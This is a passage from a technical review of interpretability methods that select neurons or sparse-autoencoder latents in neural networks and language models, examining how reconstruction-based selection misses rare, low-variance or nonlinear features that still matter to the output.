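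Neither replacement gives us one small set for the layer, because the active units can change from one token to the next.

### Neurons that control one task

A few hundred neurons across the entire model may be enough to preserve just one behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parent" and "The parents". They measured the difference between the model's logits (its scores before it converts them to probabilities) for the two verb forms, here "is" and "are".

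For each of four sentence templates, they took 300 training pairs and ranked the MLP neurons by

$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are the neuron's activations on the two openings and $m$ is the logit difference. They kept the top $k$ neurons as the circuit and set all the others to their average activation. On 40 new pairs, they then measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

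Here $m(M)$ is the average score of the intact model, $m(C)$ is the score with only the circuit working, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every neuron set to its average. "Completeness" is the same ratio computed with the circuit ablated and everything else kept, so a good circuit scores near 0. Suppose the intact model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.6, the model without the circuit scores 0.2, and the fully ablated model scores 0. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

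About 200 neurons, or about 0.04% of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, gave nearly perfect results on both measures. According to the paper's summary, around 100 are needed to control the behaviour. The circuits were about as small as those made from SAE latents, which earlier work had considered a much sparser basis than neurons.

Part of the improvement came from how Arora and colleagues computed the derivative. The common method, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over several points between two activations. They got better results from RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the network at their values on the current input. The SiLU function, for example, multiplies $x$ by a number that depends on $x$, and RelP treats that number as a constant. The model is then linear for that one input, and a single backward pass gives every neuron's effect. In the weighted error above,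 this corresponds to a separate $W$ for each input, with the logit difference as its only output.

The circuit preserves much less than a reconstruction of the layer would. Setting a neuron to its average removes only what varies between the test sentences, so the ablated neurons still supply everything the sentences have in common. The score also covers only the two verb forms, so a circuit could have a faithfulness of 1 and still lead the model to predict a different word.

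Arora and colleagues also looked at prompts that take two steps of reasoning, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. On this prompt they found 257 influential neurons and sorted 23 into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing just one neuron in the group for saying a capital switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 prompts they tried.

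Shilov and colleagues found groups of neurons that each support a computation recurring across many prompts, so a group is broader than a circuit for one task but narrower than a set for the whole layer. A group explains a prompt if it passes three tests in the same layers. First, removing the group must change the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7. Second, keeping the group and removing all other neurons except a few generally active ones must change the prediction by at most 0.2. Third, removing both the group and the neurons removed in the second test must change the prediction by at least 0.7. Without the third test, almost any group would pass the second in layers that the prediction didn't depend on.

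These tests apply to whole groups, and the neurons within a group can be redundant. Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 subsets of the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". With the other MLP neurons in those layers removed, keeping all six gave an average KL divergence of 0.06, and removing all six gave 4.56. Keeping only the strongest neuron gave 0.68, but removing any one of the six, even the strongest, and keeping the other five had almost no effect.

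If we scored each neuron by the damage from removing it alone, all six would look useless, as duplicate neurons do under reconstruction error. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Selecting neurons by the patterns they distinguish

So far, all the methods that preserve behaviour use the network's weights, gradients or outputs. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) ask whether the neurons that matter can be identified from the activations alone. They reduce each activation to its sign, so every input produces a pattern of pluses and minuses across the layer. They then choose the neurons that preserve the most information about how often each pattern occurs.

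Let $p(\phi)$ be the frequency of the full pattern $\phi$. If we keep only some of the neurons, several full patterns may look the same. We divide their combined frequency evenly among them to get an estimate $\bar{p}(\phi)$. The mapping entropy is the KL divergence between the true frequencies and this estimate:

$$S_{\text{map}} = \sum_\phi p(\phi) \log \frac{p(\phi)}{\bar{p}(\phi)}.$$

For example, suppose neurons 1 and 2 always have the same sign, and the patterns + + +, + + −, − − + and − − − occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. If we keep neurons 1 and 3, we can distinguish all four patterns, so the mapping entropy is zero. If we keep neurons 1 and 2, the estimate is 0.25 for every pattern and the mapping entropy is 0.19, so the method avoids keeping both.

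A set that reconstructs the layer doesn't always preserve what the model does. If all four patterns were equally common, the estimate of 0.25 would be correct, and keeping neurons 1 and 2 would also give a mapping entropy of zero, even though we would know nothing about neuron 3. Mapping entropy is above zero only when the patterns we can no longer tell apart had different frequencies.

This could be a serious problem in a wide layer. With thousands of neurons, nearly every token would probably have its own sign pattern, so all the observed patterns would be equally frequent. If we divide the frequencies only among patterns that occur in the data, every set of neurons has a mapping entropy of zero, and the method can't choose between them.

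Mele and colleagues worked with much smaller networks. In one experiment, a "student" network with 10 or 25 hidden neurons learned to imitate a "teacher" with 2 or 5, respectively. Minimising mapping entropy recovered the smallest set consistent with the teacher and kept additional neurons in proportion to the variability that remained in the student's hidden layer.

In another experiment, a network with 30 hidden neurons learned to separate two kinds of artificial signal. Some neurons came to respond to a small region of the input, while others had weights that alternated in sign across the whole input. The selected sets tended to favour one type, and the favoured type changed during training.

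The selected neurons also preserved performance better than random sets of the same size, both on this task and on shifted images of handwritten digits. The advantage was clearest for very small sets. Activation patterns therefore contain some information about which neurons matter for performance, at least in small networks. But random selection is a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show whether mapping entropy would do better than pivoted QR or forward selection. Those methods also require only the activations, but use their magnitudes as well as their signs.

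## Why does a reconstruction criterion pass over some computations?

Outgoing weights are one reason why a low reconstruction error can hide a large change in the output. Another is that some features barely change the layer's activations, however much the output depends on them. Suppose a feature adds $m$ to a neuron's activation on a fraction $f$ of inputs and nothing on the rest. The neuron's mean is $fm$ and its mean square is $fm^2$, so its variance is

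$$fm^2 - (fm)^2 = f(1-f)\,m^2.$$

At size 2, a neuron that is active on half the inputs has a variance of 1, and one that is active on a thousandth of them has a variance of about 0.004. If the two are uncorrelated, dropping the rare one costs 0.4% of their joint variance. The cost is the same whether later layers ignore the neuron or it decides the output every time it is active, because the formula contains nothing about later layers. To match the common neuron's variance, the rare one would need an activation of about 32 instead of 2. (The best pair in the earlier three-neuron example missed the third input for the same reason.)

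A feature usually shifts many neurons at once. If it is active on a fraction $f$ of inputs and shifts the neurons by a vector $v$ when active, it contributes $f(1-f)\|v\|^2$ to the layer's variance. The data determine $f$, but training determines the length of $v$ and may not give equally important features equally long shifts.

### Two features with the same role

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training small networks to report several independent properties of each input through separate outputs. Every feature then has the same role of determining one output.

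In the basic experiment, the inputs are strings of zeros and ones. The easy feature is the value of one bit, and the hard feature is the parity of four other bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The remaining bits are irrelevant. The network has four hidden layers, the last with 64 neurons. After training, it output both features perfectly on new inputs.

For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the last hidden layer's variance a linear regression on that feature explains. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. A set of neurons could therefore explain about 95% of this layer's variance and contain no linear information about the hard feature, even though one of the two outputs depends entirely on it.

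The hard feature's small share of the variance still affects the output. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by taking the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature, then adding or subtracting multiples of it. Shifts along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard answer on every input and left the easy answers unchanged unless the shifts were extremely large. The easy feature's direction worked the same way for the easy answers. Flipping the hard answer took a much smaller shift than flipping the easy one, as we would expect if the network relies on a smaller signal for it.

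Keeping only the top principal components of a network's activations loses the hard feature before the easy one. In one network, the top two components were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept. Removing the top components instead harmed the easy feature first. Training on more easy features made the problem worse, because each one pushed the hard feature one component further down the list.

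The pattern also appears in individual neurons. Most of the 64 respond to the easy feature, and even those that carry information about the hard one tend to vary more with the easy one. Column subset selection may therefore have no "hard" neuron to select. For example, let $e$ and $h$ be independent features with a variance of 1, and let two neurons have activations $e + 0.1h$ and $e - 0.1h$. Keeping either neuron explains 98% of their joint variance, so the other looks like a near-duplicate. But a linear decoder can recover only 1% of the variance of $h$ from one neuron, while it can recover $h$ exactly from both, because their difference is $0.2h$.

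### Difficulty, learning order and frequency

Networks learn easy features sooner, so the difference in variance might depend only on which feature the network learned first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had more variance. In ordinary training, the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

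Another reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. It can compute the XOR of two bits (1 if exactly one of them is 1) as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods use different intermediate neurons, whose activations are not linear functions of the answer. A regression on the answer alone therefore misses some of the variance that comes from computing it.

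Lampinen and colleagues regressed the activations on all 16 patterns of the four relevant bits to account for the different ways a network could compute the features. When both features were trained together, the easy feature's inputs still explained much more variance than the hard feature's. When the hard feature was trained first, this gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more. Learning order and the variety of possible computations together seem to account for most of the bias toward the easy feature in these networks.

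In the experiment on frequency, each network learned two easy and two hard features. One of each kind was present in 50% of inputs and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, although the network again output all of them perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the network learns common features earlier because they effectively get more training updates. But some of the difference would appear even if frequency had no effect on learning, because with equal shifts the formula gives the rare feature $0.09/0.25$, or 36%, of the common one's variance.

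Transformers showed similar biases on sequences of letters. Just before the output, simpler features and features that came earlier in the required answer usually explained more variance. On artificial English sentences, a noun's identity explained more variance than whether it was singular or plural, perhaps because identity has many possible values and grammatical number has only two.

The direction of the bias can also reverse. In image classifiers without residual connections, colour, the easiest feature to learn, accounted for the most variance, but in ResNets it was shape, the hardest. When the images also contained distracting objects, the ResNets were biased towards colour and texture instead. The common combination of dropout and the Adam optimiser produced a slight bias towards the hard feature in the simple networks, though only at the end of training. We therefore can't correct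 for the bias by assuming that features that account for more variance are always easier to learn.

These are small networks trained on artificial tasks designed so that every feature matters equally. In natural tasks, large features may be more important on average. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of an ImageNet classifier in which simple features tended to matter more to the network's decisions, although complex ones still contributed.

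Evidence from language models is mixed on whether the directions with the most variance are also the ones that matter most for the output. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that the two sets of directions differ in the GPT-2 family but roughly coincide in the final layers of Pythia and Qwen models. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that the two sets are 96% different in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, but most of its experiments used only 16 text samples.

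The same bias can affect any comparison that uses regression or similarity between activations. In the follow-up paper, a network that computes both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that computes only the easy feature. Some networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features.

### AND and XOR neurons

Linear reconstruction adds a separate problem, because a neuron may compute a nonlinear function of features that other neurons represent. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 1/2. The table shows the best linear estimates of their AND and their XOR.

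| $X$ | $Y$ | AND | Linear estimate of AND | XOR | Linear estimate of XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

The best linear estimate of AND is $-\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 X + \tfrac12 Y$. It is off by 0.25 on every row, so the mean squared error is $1/16$. The variance of AND is $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = 3/16$, so the regression explains two thirds of it.

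For XOR, the regression explains none of the variance. XOR is 1 half the time whether $X$ is 0 or 1, so its correlation with $X$ is zero, and by symmetry so is its correlation with $Y$. The best linear estimate is therefore the constant 0.5, even though the two bits determine XOR completely.

Whether a selection algorithm keeps an XOR neuron depends on the size of the neuron's activation. Suppose a layer has one neuron for $X$, one for $Y$ and one whose activation is $s$ times their XOR, and we can keep two. No two of these neurons are correlated, so it is best to drop the one with the least variance. The first two each have a variance of 0.25, and the third has $0.25s^2$. If $s = 2$, the XOR neuron has a variance of 1 and every algorithm should select it. If $s = 0.2$, its variance is 0.01, and keeping the other two explains 98% of the total. An algorithm can therefore drop a neuron that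 can't be linearly predicted from the others if its variance is small compared with theirs.

In the second case, a nonlinear decoder could still recover XOR from the kept neurons, but the evidence that the network computes XOR is gone. A researcher who looked only at the kept neurons would find $X$ and $Y$, and might not realise that the layer combines them.

Whether the reconstruction loses a nonlinear neuron also depends on what else is in the set. If we keep a neuron for AND together with those for $X$ and $Y$, a linear decoder can recover XOR exactly, because

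$$\text{XOR} = X + Y - 2\,\text{AND}.$$

An AND neuron with more inputs is active less often and is harder to predict linearly. The AND of $r$ independent fair bits is active on $1/2^r$ of inputs, and a linear regression on the bits explains $r/(2^r - 1)$ of its variance, which is 27% for four bits but only 1% for ten. The ten-bit neuron is active on one input in 1,024. At size 2, its variance is about 0.004, the same as that of the rare neuron at the start of this section. A neuron that detects a very specific combination of conditions can therefore be almost impossible to predict linearly from those conditions and still have almost no effect on the share explained.

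### The same bias in sparse autoencoders

SAE training also minimises squared error, so Lampinen and colleagues argue that SAEs should favour high-variance features and may neglect others that matter to the computation. They did not test this. (The massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied are an extreme case.)

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a more direct test on artificial activations with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active on each input and frequencies ranging from about three in a million to one in sixteen. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents to match the data.

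All four sparse autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

The variance formula explains how an SAE can recover so few features and still reconstruct its input fairly well. With this spread of frequencies, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 58% of the total variance, and the rarer half account for only 0.7%. An SAE could miss 1,600 features completely and lose less than one percentage point of variance explained.

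But frequency can't be the only cause. When Korznikov and colleagues gave every feature the same frequency, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. In BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's strict limit on active latents allows fewer solutions that reconstruct the data without finding its features.

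A penalty on the sum of the activations can create a further bias, against features whose effect is spread over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised decoder with a fixed dictionary. For example, suppose the directions are perpendicular and we minimise the squared error plus 0.4 times the sum of the absolute activations. The best solution shrinks each coefficient by 0.2, or to zero if it was smaller than that. A feature with a coefficient of 1 along one direction is reduced to 0.8. A feature with a coefficient of 0.1 along each of 100 directions has the same squared length, but the penalty removes it.

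### Standardising the neurons

One remedy is to divide each neuron's column by its standard deviation before selecting. Every neuron then has a variance of 1, and the share of variance explained becomes the plain average of the neurons' $R^2$ values. Dropping the rare neuron from the first example would then leave 50% of the joint variance unexplained instead of 0.4%.

But standardising also enlarges noise. Suppose a layer has 20 neurons with useful signals and 80 whose activations are tiny and random, and all 100 are uncorrelated with each other. Without standardising, an algorithm that keeps 20 neurons will select the useful ones, provided their variance is larger. After standardising, all sets of 20 reconstruct the layer equally well, and one picked at random contains four useful neurons on average. In practice, the useful neurons may still have an advantage if their signals also appear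 in other neurons, because each one then helps to reconstruct several neurons. A neuron with a rare signal that appears in no other neuron doesn't have this advantage.

The standard deviation of a rare neuron is also hard to estimate. A neuron active on one token in a thousand is active on only about ten tokens in a sample of 10,000. If it happens to be active on just one, standardising turns that activation into a value of about 100, and the neuron's entire weight depends on that token.

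Standardising doesn't help with features that share their neurons with larger ones. In the pair $e + 0.1h$ and $e - 0.1h$, both neurons have the same variance, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the selection. Keeping one neuron still explains 98% of the total variance. This could be a common problem, since most neurons in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues vary more with the easy feature.

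Whitening gives low-variance directions equal weight by rescaling the principal directions, instead of the neurons, to a variance of 1. But after complete whitening, column subset selection can no longer distinguish a good set of neurons from a bad one. If we use the original neurons to reconstruct the whitened layer, any $k$ linearly independent neurons span $k$ of its $p$ dimensions. All dimensions now count equally, so every such set explains exactly $k/p$ of the variance. We could whiten only the leading directions, but then we would have to decide which low-variance directions to ignore, which is the original problem.

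We also have no reason to think that most low-variance directions matter. Lampinen and colleagues point out that their simple network has only two outputs, so only two dimensions of its last hidden layer can affect them. The other 62 don't affect the network's behaviour, but whitening would give each of them as much weight as the two that do. Weighting errors by the outgoing weights would avoid this, at least in the last layer.

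*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) tested whitening for SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The table gives averages over the paper's settings. The last two rows are scores for removing a misleading cue from a classifier and for disabling one class without affecting the others.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
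| Variance explained | 81.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy of a classifier with one latent | 75.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Disabling one class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening made single latents better at detecting concepts in both types of SAE, but reduced variance explained by about four percentage points. In the ReLU SAEs, it also improved the other two scores. The paper reports a 372% gain in the second, but the starting value was very low, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below ordinary TopK SAEs. The changes in the other two scores for TopK were not statistically significant. Sarawatula and Klindt acknowledge that their method may use some of the SAE's capacity on noisy directions.

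The experiment doesn't fully test equal weighting, because it undoes the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so errors in high-variance directions still count more. For the ReLU SAE, whitening changes the penalty, which applies to activations computed from whitened inputs. TopK has no such penalty, which may be why whitening helped it less.

Subtracting the mean, or centring, is a milder step that can have a large effect by itself. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) studied dead latents, which are never active on any input and so can't represent anything. They found that if a layer's mean is large compared with its variation, the mean largely determines which latents are active, whatever the input. In AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure, centring lowered the share of dead latents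 before any training from 98% to under 5%. A few layers, mostly in protein and genomic models, still had dead latents because their variance was concentrated in a few directions, and whitening removed those latents. These steps were least necessary for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried.

### Reweighting and stratifying the inputs

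Another way to raise a rare feature's variance is to give more weight to the inputs that contain it. If a feature is active on a thousandth of tokens, giving each of those tokens a weight of 999 and every other token a weight of 1 makes them half of the total weight. If a neuron's activation is 2 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere, its variance then rises from 0.004 to 1.

This weighting makes the estimate of everything else much noisier. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, ten would carry half the weight. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about 40, so the weighted sample is roughly as informative as 40 equally weighted tokens. Any other property those ten tokens happen to share would also look important.

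We also have to know which tokens to reweight, which is difficult if the purpose is to discover features that nobody has identified. Researchers can sometimes use known groups instead, such as prose and computer code. Matakos, Ordozgoiti and Thejaswi (2023), in *Fair Column Subset Selection*, divide the rows of the table into two groups, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and choose one set of columns that minimises the larger of the two relative errors:

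$$\min_S \max_{g \in \{1,2\}} \frac{\|A_g - P_{g,S} A_g\|_F}{\|A_g - A_{g,k}\|_F}.$$

Here $P_{g,S}A_g$ is the best reconstruction of group $g$ from the kept columns, and $A_{g,k}$ is the group's best approximation with $k$ principal directions. Dividing by PCA's error keeps a group that is hard to reconstruct from dominating the choice of columns. *On Socially Fair Low-Rank Approximation and Column Subset Selection* (2024) studies a similar problem for any number of groups, but without this division.

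Keeping the error low on both groups can take twice as many neurons. If some neurons are active only on prose and the others only on code, a neuron kept for one group doesn't reduce the error on the other, so matching PCA's $k$ directions in each group may take $2k$ neurons. If the number of neurons is fixed, we have to accept a larger error on the more common group.

Matakos and colleagues also extend leverage scores to two groups. If the kept columns' scores in a group add up to at least $k - \varepsilon$, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the squared error for that group is at most $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ times PCA's, or twice PCA's when $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Finding the smallest set that meets this condition in both groups is NP-hard, but they give an algorithm that selects at most about 1.5 times as many columns as the smallest set.

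The method fits a separate decoder to each group, which creates another problem for neural networks. We can't fold two decoders into one set of outgoing weights unless the network can identify which group an input belongs to. The relative errors also depend on variance within each group, so the method can still easily miss a feature that is rare in both prose and code.

Without groups, we can give more weight to whichever inputs have the largest errors. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, do this when they fine-tune SAEs, using the tilted loss

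$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on input $i$. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the average loss, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest one. If 99 inputs have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the average is 1.04, but the tilted loss is 1.43 at $t = 1$ and 4.08 at $t = 5$. The unusual input may contain a rare concept, or it may simply be corrupted text, and the formula treats both in the same way. Muhamed and colleagues report that the tilted loss covers more rare concepts, but that the resulting latents give less precise control over each one.

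They also change the training data. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a general collection of web text, then fine-tuned an existing SAE on the retrieved text. At the same sparsity, this specialised SAE preserved the model's predictions on physics text better than one fine-tuned on the whole collection. Its latents also covered more of the rare words. In another test, they used specialised SAEs to remove gender information from a classifier of professions, which raised its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately by 12.5%. They needed only five example biographies to find the training text for that test. This method is practical for a researcher who knows which subject to study, but it may make rare features outside that subject even harder to find.

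Reweighting and stratifying can help only when a feature has low variance because it is rare. The parity feature in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments is present in half the inputs, so $f(1-f)$ is already at its maximum of 0.25. Its variance is low because the network represents it with small shifts, and weights based on its frequency cannot change that.

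## What do selected features leave out in language models?

Lampinen and colleagues built their networks around features they had chosen, so they could check which ones a set of directions had missed. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model. No study seems to have selected neurons or latents to reconstruct a language model's layer and then worked out which computations the selected set omits.

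The closest studies select neurons for purposes other than reconstruction. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that classifiers retrained on a few top-ranked neurons do about as well on linguistic tasks as classifiers that use every neuron. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) compares ways of ranking neurons for such tasks, since finding the best subset is NP-hard here too. Shilov and colleagues describe nine neurons that support the plural ending "-s" and nine that support the choice between "there is" and "there are". All these sets leave out whatever the task doesn't need, so they are weak evidence of what a set selected for reconstruction would leave out.

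The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it concerns SAEs. If we keep a set $S$ of latents, we can split an activation vector as follows:

$$x = b + \underbrace{\sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,d_i}_{\text{kept}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \notin S} f_i(x)\,d_i}_{\text{dropped}} + \underbrace{e(x)}_{\text{SAE error}}.$$

Selecting a subset of latents discards any information that only the dropped latents carry. The dictionary itself fails to capture whatever ends up in the error $e(x)$, and it can spread one feature over many latents. Finally, a researcher who mislabels the kept latents can overlook information they contain.

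### What no latent reconstructs

When a linear decoder rebuilds a layer from selected neurons, each rebuilt activation is a fixed linear function of the kept ones. The error is therefore a fixed linear function of the whole layer's activations, and we can compute exactly which directions the reconstruction loses. An SAE's error could be much more complicated, because different latents are active on different inputs.

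Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of an SAE's error can be predicted linearly from the activation vector. They ran 300 passages of text through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which gave about 247,000 activation vectors for each layer. They fitted a linear regression on 150,000 of the vectors and tested it on the rest. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE.

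For example, an SAE that never reconstructs the second coordinate has a linearly predictable error, which is $(0, x_2)$ on every input. Systematic shrinkage would also be predictable, since an SAE whose output is always 10% too small has an error of $0.1x$. The published Gemma SAEs do shrink their reconstructions by about 10%. Shrinkage isn't the whole explanation, though, because the predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5, so the SAEs also miss some directions much more than others.

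Engels and colleagues call the rest of the error nonlinear. When the dictionary grew but the number of active latents stayed the same, the nonlinear error's share of the total variance stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the two Gemma models and fell somewhat in other layers. They infer that the new features in larger dictionaries come from the linear part of the error, and that making SAEs larger may never remove the nonlinear part.

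One way to check whether the two parts really differ is to train a new SAE on each. The results differed only slightly. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable.

Another test measures how well a linear regression on the activation predicts the squared length of the error. Suppose a vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present at a fixed strength. If features of length 1 and 2 are present, they contribute 1 and 4 to the squared length. The squared length is then a linear function of which features are present, so the regression should predict it well. The regression predicted the squared length of the whole activation almost perfectly, but did noticeably worse for the nonlinear error. We would expect this if the nonlinear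 error contains few ordinary features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, although the argument assumes fixed strengths and real features vary in strength.

Engels and colleagues found that a better encoder reduced the error only slightly. They kept the trained directions and used gradient pursuit, a greedy method related to matching pursuit, to search for better activations on each input. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, while the nonlinear part stayed almost the same. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the model uses some of the missing information.

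This loss comes from the dictionary. Even the full set of latents leaves it out, so no subset can recover it with the SAE's own decoder. Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so selecting from a larger dictionary is unlikely to spread the errors more evenly over the text.

### How much the errors change the model's predictions

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful for their size.

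Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, though. Activations in GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream vary much more in some directions than in others. If 50 directions accounted for nearly all the variation, a random change would have, on average, only 6.5% of its squared length in those directions. The rest would be in directions where the activations barely vary, and later layers may make little use of those.

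*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison on about two million tokens with more realistic directions. They moved the original activation along the difference between two real activations, or between two artificial ones with the same mean and covariance. These changes generally had about as much effect as the SAE's errors. The match varied a lot between layers, but in layer 6 it was close for most of the SAEs they tried.

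So an SAE's error seems to do about as much harm as a step of the same length towards a plausible activation. This makes the errors much less puzzling but not harmless, since it means they lie largely in directions the model uses.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. The errors of these SAEs had little effect up to a length of about 50, but the effect grew rapidly beyond that. For comparison, two real activations in this layer are about 82 apart on average. These SAEs make larger but less damaging errors, as we would expect from their training.

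Even a correct list of active latents may not be enough to reproduce a realistic activation. Real activations in GPT-2 sit on plateaus, where a small change in any direction barely affects the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations made by adding up latents. Choosing latents to match the statistics and geometry of those in real activations made the artificial ones more realistic, but they still lacked plateaus. The relevant information may lie in which latents occur together, which a selected set with one label per latent doesn't record.

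The project *what is the functional role of sae errors* gives an example of what SAE errors can contain. The researchers studied subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". When they replaced the residual stream's SAE errors at the last token with their averages in all but the final two layers, faithfulness, as Arora and colleagues measured it for their circuits, fell to 0.13.

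Restoring the original values of as few as three latents from layers 16 to 21 brought faithfulness back to 1. Restoring only the most important latent in layer 18, which responds to plural subjects, had no effect. One explanation is that the errors hold intermediate steps in the computation of the later latents. But the restored latents probably already contain most of the answer, so restoring them could raise faithfulness regardless of what the errors contained. The researchers say their results are preliminary and list other explanations, including features that the earlier SAEs failed to learn.

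In the same project, an average score hid what a circuit left out. The circuit, made of about 1,000 latents and error terms, had an average faithfulness of 0.83 across all the sentences. Some individual scores were extreme because the formula divides by a number close to zero when the model is unsure. The model was confident on a third of the sentences, and the average for those was 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest, although all had the same grammatical structure.

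### Fifteen latents for names

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE that reconstructs a layer of GPT-2 small almost completely, but the latents with a clear label cover only part of the layer. He used prompts of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the [place], Tom gave a [object] to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The prompts drew on 16 names, seven places and seven objects. He trained the SAE, which has 1,024 latents, on the residual stream at layer 9 for the final token of 2,000 prompts. It explained 99.7% of the variance on new prompts.

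For every name, he found a latent that was strongly active when that name was the answer (an average of 30 to 52) and much less active when the name belonged to the other person in the sentence (0 to 7). He then measured how much variance these latents explained, keeping the SAE's own coefficients. For comparison, he kept the most active latents of any kind on each prompt.

| Latents kept | Most active on each prompt | Fixed set of name latents |
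|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 84% | 21.2% |
| 15 | not given | 30.7% |
| 20 | 95% | not applicable |

The columns are not a fair comparison of latents chosen for reconstruction with latents chosen for their meaning. The ten latents that explain 84% can differ from prompt to prompt, while the fifteen name latents are fixed. Only one name is the answer on each prompt, so most of the fifteen probably have activations near zero. In that case the set supplies about one large activation per prompt, and it is fairer to compare it with the 25% that a single latent explains.

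Each name is the answer on about 6% of prompts, and each of the fifteen name latents explains about 2% of the variance. If each latent works mainly on the prompts for its own name, it explains roughly a third of the variance on those prompts, which seems reasonable. Munigety did not test fifteen fixed latents selected for reconstruction, so we don't know how much better such a set would do.

The 23,520 possible prompts differ only in the two names, their order, the place and the object. The 69% of the variance that the fifteen name latents leave out must therefore come from these differences or their combinations, including whatever part of the correct name the latents miss. The SAE has latents for nearly all of that variance, so the loss comes from keeping only the latents that a person had labelled as names.

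The labels also miss some of the information about names. On the relevant prompts, setting one name latent to zero lowered the model's preference for the correct name from about 3.8 logits by an average of 0.67. The model was still correct on 98.4% of prompts after ablating all fifteen name latents, so it must be able to get the answer from something else, such as other latents or later layers.

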